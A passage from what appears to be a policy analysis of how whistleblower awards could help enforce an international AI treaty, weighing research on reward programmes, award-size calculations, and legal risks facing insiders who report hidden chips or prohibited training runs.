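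These are relative reductions. Berger and Lee cite an estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies commit fraud. A 17% reduction, the midpoint of their range, would lower the number from 112 to 93 in every 1,000. They also found that exposure to the state laws reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, and that laws with stronger financial incentives had a larger effect. In an earlier dissertation, Lee estimated the effect of the state laws at 7%, which suggests that the estimate depends on the model's design.

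The main weakness is that Berger and Lee could not observe fraud directly. They used the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to have manipulated them. A lower score could mean that managers stopped cheating, or that they found a method the F-score doesn't detect. Berger and Lee did not estimate what the awards cost companies, although Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that they found no significant effect on audit fees.

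Medicare provides a more direct measure, because the government records every bill. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) studied four kinds of spending that whistleblowers had challenged in court. His research poster lists them as unnecessary hospital admissions, Botox, a spinal procedure called kyphoplasty, and extra payments for unusually expensive patients. For each, he combined data on similar kinds of care that the lawsuits did not affect to estimate how much Medicare would have spent if there had been no lawsuits.

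Leder-Luis estimated that Medicare spent $18.9 billion less over the five years after the suits began than it would have without them. The defendants paid $1.9 billion in settlements. By comparison, all whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act cost federal agencies and courts less than $108.5 million in 2018. He found no sign that the kyphoplasty suits had harmed patients by discouraging needed care.

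Leder-Luis selected some of the largest successful cases, so the average whistleblower suit probably saves much less. He also measured the effect of these suits, not of having an award law. Without such a law, government auditors might still have discovered some of the frauds later, and some of the whistleblowers might have come forward anyway.

Whistleblowers earn nothing for the fraud that their suits prevent in later years, so a share of the fine poorly reflects the value of a report. Even at 30%, awards on the $1.9 billion would come to $570 million, or 3% of the estimated $18.9 billion in savings.

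Awards may also deter some violations but not others. Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi analysed about 3,149 SEC enforcement actions with sanctions above $1 million from 2011 to 2025. Actions involving bad record-keeping accounted for about $33.3 billion of the $55.8 billion in sanctions, while insider trading accounted for $666 million. They suggest that tips draw the SEC towards misconduct that leaves records inside one company. They work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, though their conclusion is partly critical of the SEC's programme.

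The SEC doesn't reveal which cases began with a tip, so this explanation is unproven. Record-keeping penalties also include $5.8 billion from a campaign against bankers' use of private messaging apps, which investigators pursued mostly through routine examinations. But the same problem could arise under an AI agreement. A cooling engineer can see a thousand undeclared chips in one hall, but if a developer spread the work across dozens of small sites, each within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, no technician at any one site would see a violation.

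### Does money displace moral motives?

Some people would report a violation because they think they should, and payment might weaken that motive. Economists call this crowding out. An engineer who would have reported a dangerous training run out of duty may worry that colleagues will think she did it for the money. She may also start to treat the decision as a transaction and decide that the award is too small.

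Surveys of whistleblowers suggest that moral motives persist when money is available. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim et al., 2010) reports interviews with people who had brought qui tam suits and stood to receive a share of the recovery. The main motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their 30 cases and a financial one in 27%. However, people have an obvious reason to describe their motives generously, and neither group includes anyone whom an offer of money discouraged from reporting.

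In an experiment for *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 American employees how they would respond to misconduct at work under different legal rules. When the misconduct strongly offended employees' morals, a reward could be unnecessary or even make them less willing to report it. The size of the reward mattered much more for other misconduct. The situations were imagined, so nobody had to risk a job, a weakness shared by the polls in Melman's disarmament study.

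In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment with real payments, in which participants could report law-breaking that benefited their group at other people's expense. Financial rewards made reporting substantially more likely and did little to reduce people's concern for what others thought of them. The sums and risks were tiny compared with those facing an engineer in a hidden data centre, so the result is better evidence about motives than about how many insiders would come forward.

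These experiments suggest that a small award is the riskiest choice. An award of $1,000 could make a report look mercenary without making up for lost income, whereas one large enough to replace that income would enable people who already want to report to do so. The size of award needed may also depend on how serious the violation seems. Someone who believes that a secret training run could endanger the world may need protection more than an incentive to report, while a contractor who sees only a missing form may do nothing unless the award is large.

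A treaty body could reduce the risk of crowding out by letting insiders decline the award or give it to a charity. It could also wait until they have submitted their information to ask whether they want to claim the award, so that the reporting form doesn't begin by mentioning money.

### Internal reporting and tighter secrecy

Companies often object that awards encourage staff to go straight to the authorities when a manager could have fixed the problem. The Institute for Legal Reform proposed capping awards at 10% for anyone who sues without first using the company's reporting system.

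Dey and colleagues found no sign that larger awards discouraged internal reporting. More than half of the employee whistleblowers in the court documents they studied had reported internally before suing, and that proportion did not fall after the rulings that raised awards. Suits by people who had gone directly to the authorities settled somewhat more often (about 30%, against 25%), so skipping internal reporting was not a sign of a weak case.

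Their sample omits employees who told a manager and saw the problem fixed, since they had no reason to sue. If awards made such people rarer, the data would not show it. *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to be Unsubstantiated* (Leeb, 2025) describes research by the law professor Masaki Iwasaki that also found no harm to internal reporting. Iwasaki argues that people who care about others will want to stop the damage quickly, even if they lose an award by doing so. Leeb's article appeared in an outlet that campaigns for awards, and she was an intern at a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

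An internal report can be the fastest way for an AI company to stop an accidental breach. An engineer might notice that a training run is about to pass the legal limit because someone entered the wrong number of chips, and her manager could correct the error that afternoon. But if the company or government planned the violation, an internal report would warn the people responsible, so a treaty should not reduce a whistleblower's award for going directly to inspectors.

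A violator can also respond to awards by telling its staff less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes an economic model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator. In the model, moderate awards lead to some reports and some repairs. If the award is very large, the manager expects a report and keeps the defect secret, so the worker can neither fix it nor report it. Nan and Zheng did not test the model with data.

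An award is more likely to backfire when a government already plans to keep a violation secret, because it may respond by telling fewer people. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden data centre and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 18%. A relative increase of 6.9% in each person's chance, like the rise in lawsuits that Dey and colleagues found, would raise it to only 19%. An award that doubled each person's chance would raise it to 33%. But if the government then let only 50 people know, the chance would fall below 10%, less than the 18% with 200 people and no award.

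Awards could hinder a violation even if nobody ever claims one, because a government worried about informants may keep most of a project's workers ignorant of its purpose. Such a project will probably run more slowly and make more mistakes, and it can't easily hide a building from the people who cool and power it. The benefit depends on whether the government can do the work with so few informed people.

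### Britain's change of policy

British regulators examined the American programmes in 2014 and advised against copying them. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise financial firms, told Parliament they had seen no empirical evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports. They warned that awards could encourage malicious accusations, tempt people to lure colleagues into wrongdoing, and make witnesses less credible in court. They also thought awards would benefit only a few people and be expensive to administer.

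The claim about evidence was too strong even then, because Dyck and colleagues had already published their comparison of health care with other industries. Most of the better studies came later. In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo argued that the available research contradicted or failed to support most of the regulators' objections. Spagnolo also worked on the laboratory experiment that found little crowding out, so the paper and the experiment are not independent.

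The objection that awards make witnesses less credible is harder to answer with statistics on lawsuits, since most lawsuits end before a jury hears any testimony. A defence lawyer can always ask an informant how much she expects to earn. Her credibility would matter less under an AI agreement if her report only told inspectors where to look, since they could count the chips themselves.

British opinion then moved towards awards. In December 2024 the Royal United Services Institute, a security research organisation in London, said in a report that they had a role in fighting economic crime. In November 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, introduced a scheme modelled on those of the United States and Canada. If a tip leads the authority to collect at least £1.5 million in extra tax, it may, at its discretion, pay the informant 15–30% of that amount.

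Britain's decision shows that a government can change its mind about awards, but it is too early to tell whether they work there because large tax cases take years. The tax authority could provide much better evidence than the American programmes have if it published how many tips it received before and after the change, and how many led to additional tax.

### Secret state projects

Nobody has measured whether awards expose secret government projects. The field studies cover companies that overcharged the government or misled investors in the United States, where courts could make them pay. An engineer who reports her government's data centre may go to prison, which is a greater risk than losing a job for suing a hospital. The same award would probably persuade fewer people in her position, but studies of American lawsuits can't be used to estimate how many fewer.

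The deterrence results are even harder to apply. A company manager can weigh the profit from fraud against the fine, but a government that believes a secret AI project will give it a military advantage may accept the risk of exposure, especially if the other parties can do little in response. Leder-Luis also found large savings because false billing would otherwise have continued for years and many hospitals and doctors were doing it. A prohibited training run may finish before anyone exposes it. Only a few states could run such a project, so exposing one would deter few others.

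Reporting a violation of an AI agreement might be easier than bringing a case under the fraud laws. Nguyen and Perez thought that whistleblowers struggled to identify and pursue a case, since a qui tam suit requires a lawyer, a legal theory and evidence of how much money the government lost. The cooling engineer would only need to recognise undeclared chips and send an address. She might respond more to an award than a nurse who has to sue her employer would, provided that she knows the rules and has a safe way to send the report.

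The parties could find out more by adding awards to the test that Szilard proposed. A government could hide 40 small clusters of chips, then offer $50,000 for finding each of 20 chosen at random and $1 million for each of the others. People would have to learn which award applied to their own site without learning that the site was a test. If they reported 15 of the clusters with the larger award and only five of those with the smaller one, the parties would have good evidence that the larger award increases reporting. The test would compare awards for the kind of information that an AI agreement needs, although it would not reproduce the fear of prison.

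## How large an award must be to cover the cost of reporting

The cooling engineer would lose about $1 million, or five years' pay, by reporting a violation. A researcher at a leading AI company could lose many times as much, because she receives much of her pay in shares and forfeits some of them if she leaves. An award that covers the engineer's loss may be far too small for the researcher, who may be the only one able to prove that a prohibited training run took place.

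### What an AI insider could lose

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to disclose its staff's shareholdings when it went public in November 2026. On 30 September it had about 5,300 employees, and holders of its share options had paper gains of $119 billion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested, so the holders could already collect it. The other $46 billion averages about $8.7 million per employee, and people who leave a company normally forfeit unvested options.

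Anthropic also grants restricted shares, most of which staff earn over four years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that in June the company still had $23.7 billion of the cost of these shares to record, compared with $2.9 billion for work already done. That suggests staff had not yet earned most of the shares.

The filing does not show what any individual owns. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a reported total of $232 billion in employee holdings, or about $44 million per employee. But Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that up to 2,800 employees, about half, hold more than $10 million. If so, a typical employee holds closer to $10 million than $44 million. Both Hill's figures and lower ones from the research firm Sacra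 come from models.

The largest reported figure comes only from a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Someone who owns $10 million in vested shares can live without a salary, which makes reporting easier. But if her report cuts the share price by 20%, she loses $2 million, and selling her shares first could be illegal insider trading. Companies may also use shares to keep staff quiet. *A fresh look at whistleblower rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) cites research showing that firms grant ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances.

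Ordinary whistleblowers lose much less. Kenny and Fotaki's *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* reports a 2018 survey of 92 people who had left their roles after speaking out. On average, reporting had cost them $284,585 each, and those whose income fell had lost $634,936. Four in ten had spent more than 1,000 hours on their disclosures. The respondents were found through support groups, so they may have had more help than most whistleblowers.

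Finding another job could be especially hard in AI because few companies do frontier research and many of their staff know one another. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of Rewards* cites a Bradley University study in which 64% of whistleblowers said their industry had blacklisted them. A researcher on a secret state project may have no shares to lose, but she could go to prison, and the police could punish her family. No sum of money makes up for that, so an award scheme for state projects depends on getting people out safely.

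### Beri and Baker's 30 cases

Only Beri and Baker have studied what happened to whistleblowers in order to design awards for AI. They drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and a fifth involved intelligence work. Many results are ranges because the sources often left gaps. The lower figure assumes that the outcome being measured happened in none of the unclear cases, and the upper figure assumes that it happened in all of them.

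Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including 20–30% who were dismissed. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%. Four people received death threats, and three of them worked for private companies.

Moral motives were far more common than financial ones, and at least a third of the 30 whistleblowers had a grudge. Money might have been the only motive for just one of them, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. But most of them had no legal way to get an award, so the small number of financial motives is weak evidence of how many people an award would attract.

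A more serious problem for setting an award is that the sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, most of them famous. It leaves out the people a larger award is supposed to persuade, those who discovered a fraud but kept quiet because of what they would lose. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent, but the information was too sparse to publish.

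They favoured a percentage above the usual 10–30% because violators of AI rules may gain a great deal and insiders may give up very lucrative careers. They did not calculate what percentage would be enough. They also warned that introducing very high fines and awards all at once could give AI companies an argument against accepting audits.

### Calculating the award

If an insider cares only about money, reporting is worthwhile when

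p × W / (1 + r)^T ≥ C

W is the award, p is her chance of receiving it, and T is the number of years she must wait. C is what reporting costs her. r is the discount rate, which accounts for money being worth less to her the later it arrives.

Suppose the researcher would lose $5 million in unvested shares and $2.5 million in pay, and would spend $500,000 on lawyers and $500,000 on moving and security. These illustrative figures add up to a cost, C, of $8.5 million. At a discount rate of 5%, she needs an award of about $54 million if she has a 20% chance of being paid after five years, or about $15 million if she has a 60% chance of being paid after one year.

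| Chance of payment | Delay | Award the researcher needs | Fine needed at 30% | Fine needed at 10% | Award the cooling engineer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | $54 million | $181 million | $542 million | $6.4 million |
| 20% | 1 year | $45 million | $149 million | $446 million | $5.3 million |
| 60% | 5 years | $18 million | $60 million | $181 million | $2.1 million |
| 60% | 1 year | $15 million | $50 million | $149 million | $1.8 million |

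Few fines are this large. The $95 million export penalty against Cadence could support an award of at most $28.5 million under the Senate's chip-smuggling bill. SEC awards averaged $8.8 million in fiscal year 2023 but only $1.25 million in 2025 (Wang 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). The 2025 average would not be enough for even the cooling engineer in the best of these four cases.

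Making payment more likely reduces the necessary award much more than making it faster does. Tripling the researcher's chance of payment cuts the necessary award by two-thirds, while reducing the delay from five years to one cuts it by less than a fifth. Delay matters more if she has lost her income and has to borrow. At 20% interest, the award she needs in the worst case rises from $54 million to $106 million.

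An award doesn't have to persuade everyone, because one good report may be enough. If the treaty body only needs to learn that a hall contains undeclared chips, it can set the award just high enough to persuade contractors like the cooling engineer. It needs to persuade researchers only for violations that contractors can't see, such as a prohibited training run on declared chips. Hill estimates that about 200 Anthropic employees hold less than $1 million in shares, and some of them might know enough to report such a run for a smaller award.

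### Risk, conscience and anonymity

The formula assumes that the researcher would accept any gamble that pays off on average, but most people would refuse an 80% chance of ruin for a 20% chance of a fortune. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to her well-being. Suppose the researcher's savings, shares and future earnings are worth $10 million in total, and reporting would leave her with $1.5 million before any award. Under that assumption, she would report for a 20% chance of payment only if the award were about $20 billion, even if it arrived immediately. With a 60% chance, $34 million would be enough.

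The exact figures depend on the assumption, but no realistic award can make up for a low chance of payment if a researcher is risking most of what she has. A government that wants researchers to report would do better to guarantee part of the award than to offer a larger one.

Moral motives reduce the necessary award. If the researcher would willingly give up $6 million to stop a dangerous training run, the award has to cover only the other $2.5 million. In the worst case in the table, she would then need $16 million instead of $54 million. Beri and Baker found that nearly all whistleblowers had moral motives, but this doesn't show how much the whistleblowers would have sacrificed, so nobody can reliably estimate the reduction. Experiments suggest that very small awards can weaken such motives.

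Anonymity can reduce the necessary award more than a moral motive can, because an insider who stays anonymous keeps her job and her shares. If she had a 50% chance of remaining anonymous, her expected cost would fall by half, and so would the award she needed. Four people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Four cases are too few to estimate the risk of exposure. An award adds to that risk, because a researcher who suddenly has $15 million may attract attention. The treaty body could let her collect the money years later, after she has left the company for other reasons.

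### What economic models recommend

An award large enough to persuade an insider to report may not be the best one for the public. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models the best award when reporting has a personal cost and money may attract false reports. In the model, the best award does not keep rising with the whistleblower's cost. A plausible reason is that, beyond some point, an award large enough for honest insiders would attract too many liars, and the government would do better to hire investigators. Awards are better than investigators in the model when the risk of false reports is low enough.

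*Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati 2017) finds that the smallest award that would deter violations rises with the insider's cost, the chance that a true report fails, and the violator's gain relative to the penalty. Beri and Baker cite the 2016 article for the claim that the best award rises with the whistleblower's cost, but that claim fits the 2017 model better.

Suppose a company would gain $60 million from a prohibited training run and the fine is $100 million. The run is unprofitable only if it raises the company's chance of paying the fine by more than 60 percentage points. If the fine were $200 million, an increase of just over 30 points would be enough, so fewer insiders would need to report and the award could be smaller. Minor violations can therefore require larger awards than serious ones if the penalties for them are much lighter.

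An award set as a percentage of the fine is smallest when the fine is small, which is when the award should be largest under this model. Givati also noted that the rules for setting SEC and tax awards include none of the factors in his model.

False reports also make deterrence harder. If an honest company has a 20% chance of paying the $100 million fine because of a false report, a guilty company's chance must exceed 80% for the law to deter it. In Givati's model, a larger award fixes this because it brings in more true reports than false ones. An AI treaty body could instead let fewer false reports succeed, since inspectors can check them by counting chips.

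These results assume that exposure leads to punishment, which may not be true of a secret state project. An award could still be worth paying, because the other parties would learn about the project.

*An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) examines how severely regulators should punish violators and how often they should pursue tips. In the model, the best policy depends on what motivates whistleblowers, but regulators generally should not impose the highest possible penalty or pursue every tip, even if pursuing tips costs nothing.

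Raising the fine is one way to increase an award that is set as a percentage of it, but a larger fine could also deter some of the people the award is meant to encourage. An employee who only wants to stop a dangerous project may keep quiet if the fine would bankrupt the company and put her colleagues out of work, although one with a grudge may find a ruinous fine attractive.

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models awards together with punishments for lying. When employers are likely to retaliate, nobody in the model reports if the award is below a certain minimum. Larger awards require tougher punishment for fabricated reports, and neither awards nor punishments work well if courts often make mistakes.

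In their model, the award must also cover the money that guilty managers can offer an employee to stay silent if she reports to them first. The researcher who needs $15 million to report would need more if her company offered her $3 million in extra shares to drop the matter.

### Can an award be larger than the fine?

An award must be large enough to cover the cost of reporting, but, as Beri and Baker point out, it should also be smaller than the fine. Otherwise, an insider and her employer could profit by staging a violation.

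This maximum can make an adequate award impossible. In the worst case in the table, the researcher needs $54 million, so a $40 million fine would not be enough even if she received all of it. Beri and Baker's proposal to pay more than 30% would help when the fine was a little too small, but not in this case. The law would instead have to increase the fine, make payment more likely or cover some of her costs in another way.

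If the violator is a state and there is no fine, the largest safe award depends on what the state loses when inspectors find the chips. Suppose a government spends $31 million on a thousand H100s, hides them, and has an agent report them for a $54 million award. If the treaty body confiscated every chip, the government would still come out $23 million ahead, minus the cost of the building and any sanctions. The United States or China would be very unlikely to damage its reputation for that amount. A small, poor state might, and so might a corrupt official who didn't care what the country lost.

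The parties could require the violating state to repay the award. A government would then not profit from staging a violation, because it would be paying its own agent. This would not stop a corrupt official, who would share the award while taxpayers covered the repayment. The treaty body should therefore find out who ordered and paid for the chips before it releases most of the money, although honest insiders would wait longer.

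### Comparing ways to pay

An award set as a percentage of the fine is easy to justify to the public and rises with the size of the violation. It also attracts lawyers. Nyreröd and Spagnolo note that American lawyers often take about 30% of an award and charge nothing if they lose, which gives them a reason to find good cases and turn away weak ones. Because that fee comes out of the award, a researcher who needed to keep $15 million would have to win about $21 million.

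A fixed sum can cover an insider's costs when there is no fine, but governments have tended to set such sums too low. South Korea's competition authority offered informants at most about $19,000 in 2002. By 2012, according to Nyreröd and Spagnolo, it had raised the maximum three times, to $2.8 million, partly because too few people reported. Low maximums may also attract the wrong informants, because a junior employee with a vague suspicion risks little by reporting it, while an executive with proof may risk a great deal for the same payment.

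The treaty body could combine the two by paying a share of any fine, with a guaranteed minimum for a confirmed violation. A minimum of $1 million would be too low even for the cooling engineer, who needs $1.8 million in the best case in the table. She would also receive nothing if inspectors never entered the hall to confirm the violation. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) describes schemes that let a regulator pay even without a successful prosecution. These schemes make payment possible in more cases but leave the decision to officials.

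Paying an insider's lawyers early would help her before anyone has decided on the award, and it could also reduce the size of the award. If the treaty body paid the researcher's legal bills, she would not have to give up 30% of her award, and $15 million would again be enough. But the treaty body would have to screen cases itself, because lawyers with guaranteed fees have less reason to reject weak ones. It could pay for a first consultation on request and for further work only after it had checked part of the report.

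Replacing an insider's income would also reduce the award she needs. Payments could begin once the treaty body judged her report credible and stop when she found a similar job. Suppose the researcher could count on $3.5 million in help with lost pay, legal fees and moving. The award would then have to cover only the $5 million in shares she would lose, so she would need about $9 million in the best case instead of $15 million.

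*Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) gives another reason to base awards on a worker's earnings. Employers may avoid hiring people who could later report them, which wastes talent. In the paper's model, awards based on the worker's productivity do better than awards based on what the employer gained from breaking the law. Pay is an imperfect measure of productivity. A formula based on pay would also give the researcher much more than the cooling engineer for the same information, which would look unfair, although the researcher would also give up much more by reporting.

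An insider in an authoritarian country is in most danger while inspectors are still asking for access, so residence abroad granted only after the treaty body confirms the violation would come too late. She and her family would need the right to leave from the start.

The best offer would combine these forms of payment. Legal help, replacement income and residence would cover the losses an insider is sure to suffer, and the award would cover the rest. The guaranteed help would attract some people with false reports, so the treaty body should demand evidence it can check before paying replacement income.

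### The incentive to wait

Large awards can give insiders a reason to let a violation continue. Suppose the fine for an undeclared data centre grows by 10% a month, and an engineer's award for reporting it grows at the same rate. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else will report first and take the award, waiting a month raises her expected award by 4.5%. If the chance is 15%, waiting lowers it by 6.5%. People are therefore more likely to wait when few others know about the violation, as in a secret project.

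An award that rises with the number of chips discourages people from staging small violations, but it has the same weakness, because the engineer might wait until the hall was full before reporting. The treaty body could reduce the incentive to wait by counting chips the operator has ordered as well as those already installed.

Unvested shares give the researcher another reason to wait. If her $5 million in shares vests evenly over four years, she loses $1.25 million less by reporting a year later. In the table's best case, an immediate report would have to earn her about $2.2 million more than a late one to cancel that advantage. The treaty body could instead compensate her for the shares that were still unvested when she reported.

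Employees who wait to report a violation also don't give the company an early warning. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising the outside award initially makes employees more likely to report internally, but if the award becomes large enough, that probability falls to zero. The best award in the model balances the violations that internal warnings prevent against those that the threat of outside reports deters.

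At least two-thirds of the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for a fraud that lasts several years but far too slow for a prohibited training run. A treaty could reduce the award by 5% for each week that an insider waited after her first safe chance to report. The reductions should stop at, say, half the award, or an insider who had waited too long would have little reason to report.

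## Paying foreign nationals and government employees

An award is no use to an engineer who isn't allowed to claim it or would go to prison for accepting it. American agencies already pay foreigners who report companies. However, the SEC doesn't pay employees of foreign governments, who are the most likely to know about a state's secret AI project.

### How many people abroad receive awards

People in 61 foreign countries reported to the SEC in 2015, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Highlights Success of International Whistleblower Program*. The number of countries had risen to 99 by fiscal year 2021, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress*.

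Most SEC tips still come from Americans. The D&O Diary's *SEC Record Number of Whistleblower Tips and Awards During FY 2020* (2020) puts the foreign share that year at about 11%, or roughly 760 of 6,911 tips. Canada accounted for 91, the United Kingdom for 84, China for 67, Colombia for 48 and India for 43. For fiscal year 2025, the SEC listed the leading countries as Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China, in that order. Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) notes that India and Australia were in the top five a year earlier. With so few tips from each country, one persistent sender could change the ranking.

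The 67 tips from China may not have come from Chinese nationals, and they don't show that the SEC paid anyone there. The clearest figure on payments is from fiscal year 2021, when about 20% of the 108 people who received SEC awards, or about 22, lived outside the United States. That was a sharp increase, since Compliance Week had counted only about 13 awards to people overseas by July 2019. The 20% share of awards is higher than the 11% share of tips, but most awards are for tips from several years earlier, so the difference doesn't prove that foreign tips are better. The SEC didn't publish the foreign share of awards for fiscal year 2025.

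Other American authorities pay foreigners, including ship crews who report pollution. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, awarded $24.3 million to a South Korean who had been a safety engineer at Hyundai (Nicodemus, 2021). Hyundai had fired him in 2016 and accused him of leaking trade secrets. Like the cooling engineer, he learned of a violation through his work and reported it to an authority outside his own country. But the American agency could fine Hyundai because it sells cars in the United States.

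### An award without protection

Under American law, a foreigner may be paid for a report but not protected from being fired for making it. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014). Liu, who lived in Taiwan, was a compliance officer for the German company Siemens. He alleged that colleagues had made improper payments to officials in North Korea and China to sell medical equipment, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Second Circuit Dodd-Frank Act's Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Foreign Tipsters*. After he told his superiors, he said, Siemens reduced his authority, demoted him and fired him.

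Liu sued under the American law that created the SEC's awards and also bans retaliation. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, ruled that he would lose even if he proved everything he alleged, because Congress had not indicated that the ban applied abroad. Zuckerman Law's *Five Takeaways from the Second Circuit’s Dodd-Frank Decision in Liu v. Siemens* explains that Siemens had shares listed in New York, but the court considered that connection too slight.

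He had also argued that protection should extend as far as awards do. Orrick's *Second Circuit Holds Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* (2014) quotes the court's reply, which accepted for the sake of argument that foreigners could claim awards but still refused them protection. The distinction has some logic, because an American agency that sends money to Taipei interferes less with Taiwan than an American court that tells employers there whom they may fire. About five weeks after the decision, the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million to someone living abroad.

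The gap widened in one respect in 2018, when the Supreme Court held that the ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only her manager has no protection under it, even in the United States. The SEC may excuse a delay in reporting if the claimant lives abroad and might not have the law's protection.

An AI agreement could close this gap more easily than American law can. Each party controls the employers on its own territory, so if all parties banned retaliation, the engineer would not need a foreign court to protect her job. That would work against a private employer, but if her government owned the hall, the authority responsible for protecting her would also be her employer's client.

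### Why the SEC excludes foreign officials

eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms* bars the SEC from giving an award to anyone who works for a foreign government or any of its departments, agencies or "instrumentalities", or who did so when she acquired the information. An official who resigns and emigrates before reporting is therefore still ineligible. The rule also excludes people who obtained information from someone else in order to evade it, so she can't easily have a relative claim the award for her.

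The exclusion for American government employees is much narrower. It covers employees of the SEC, the Justice Department, financial regulators and law enforcement organisations, and the SEC has interpreted the last category narrowly enough that many public employees remain eligible, according to Constantine Cannon's *Government Employees are Now Clearly Eligible for SEC Whistleblower Awards*. An accountant at the US Department of Agriculture could generally claim an award for reporting fraud, while one at Brazil's agriculture ministry could not.

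Congress did not write the foreign exclusion into the law, as the National Whistleblower Center (2011) pointed out while the SEC was drafting its rules. The Center asked the SEC to exclude only the foreign equivalents of American prosecutors and financial regulators. It accepted that the government might have to refuse an award in exceptional cases, if paying would damage foreign relations, disrupt cooperation under a treaty or encourage corruption.

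The best arguments for a general ban on awards to government employees are that awards could discourage cooperation between governments and encourage corruption. The SEC relies on foreign regulators to send it bank records, and they may stop if it pays their staff for tips. An official could take a bribe, report the company that paid it, and collect an award as well. Even an honest official may start to treat confidential files as something to sell.

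The case against the ban is that officials often know the most. Foreign bribery involves an official by definition, so the ban excludes potential witnesses on the receiving side of every bribe. The National Whistleblower Center also objected that the ban would put private companies at a disadvantage, because their employees could earn awards for reporting them, while employees of state-owned competitors could not. It noted that American courts had recognised asylum claims by officials who exposed corruption in China, Russia, Ukraine and several other countries, which makes it hard for the US government to argue that rewarding such officials is always improper.

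For a state-run AI project, the ban would exclude nearly everyone whose information is worth paying for. Suppose a defence ministry owns the hall. The ban would exclude the ministry researchers who know what the chips are computing, the procurement officer who knows how many arrived, and the official who left the hall out of the declaration. The cooling engineer could claim an award because she works for a contractor, but she only knows how many racks there are. A government that understood the rule could disqualify her too by putting her on the public payroll before she saw the hall.

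Companies with close ties to the state would also be a problem. In 2014 an American appeals court defined an "instrumentality" under the foreign bribery law as an entity that a government controls and that performs a function the government treats as its own. If the same definition applied to awards, it could cover a laboratory that looks private but trains models on government orders.

The draft AI treaty avoids these problems by including public officials among the people it protects. But it needs some exclusion, because an inspector whose job is to find undeclared chips shouldn't earn $5 million each time she finds some. The CFTC's rule, as FindLaw gives it, is a better model than the SEC's because it denies awards only to the staff of foreign regulators and law enforcement organisations, and still protects them from retaliation.

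An AI agreement could similarly exclude the treaty body's staff and the national officials who enforce the agreement from awards. It would need an exception for an inspector whose superiors order her to ignore a hall, since she may be the only person who can show that the government knew about it. The treaty could let her claim an award if she reported the hall to her own agency and the agency did nothing for, say, two weeks. If reporting to her agency would put her in danger, she could go straight to the treaty body.

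The National Whistleblower Center's proposal would also have let the State Department advise on awards to officials. The parties should not copy that provision. A government in trade talks with China might decide that paying a Chinese official would harm relations, even if the official's report was accurate.

### What an informant could be charged with at home

A foreign authority may be willing to pay an engineer whose own country would treat her report as a serious crime. China's criminal law punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets or intelligence to an organisation or person outside the country, so it could cover a report to the treaty body. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, but especially serious cases can bring a life sentence, or death if the harm to the state is grave enough.

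China broadened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover documents and data that relate to national security but are not state secrets. The law could therefore cover a data center's address and rack count, even if no official had classified them.

In the United States, the Espionage Act of 1917 protects information about national defence. Anyone who gives it to a person not entitled to receive it can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Anyone who passes it to a foreign government, with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help another country, can be imprisoned for life or, in narrow circumstances, executed. The Act has no public-interest defence. An American who reported an ordinary commercial data centre would probably not break it, but one who reported a secret Pentagon data centre might. If convicted, she would also forfeit any money that a foreign government had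 paid her.

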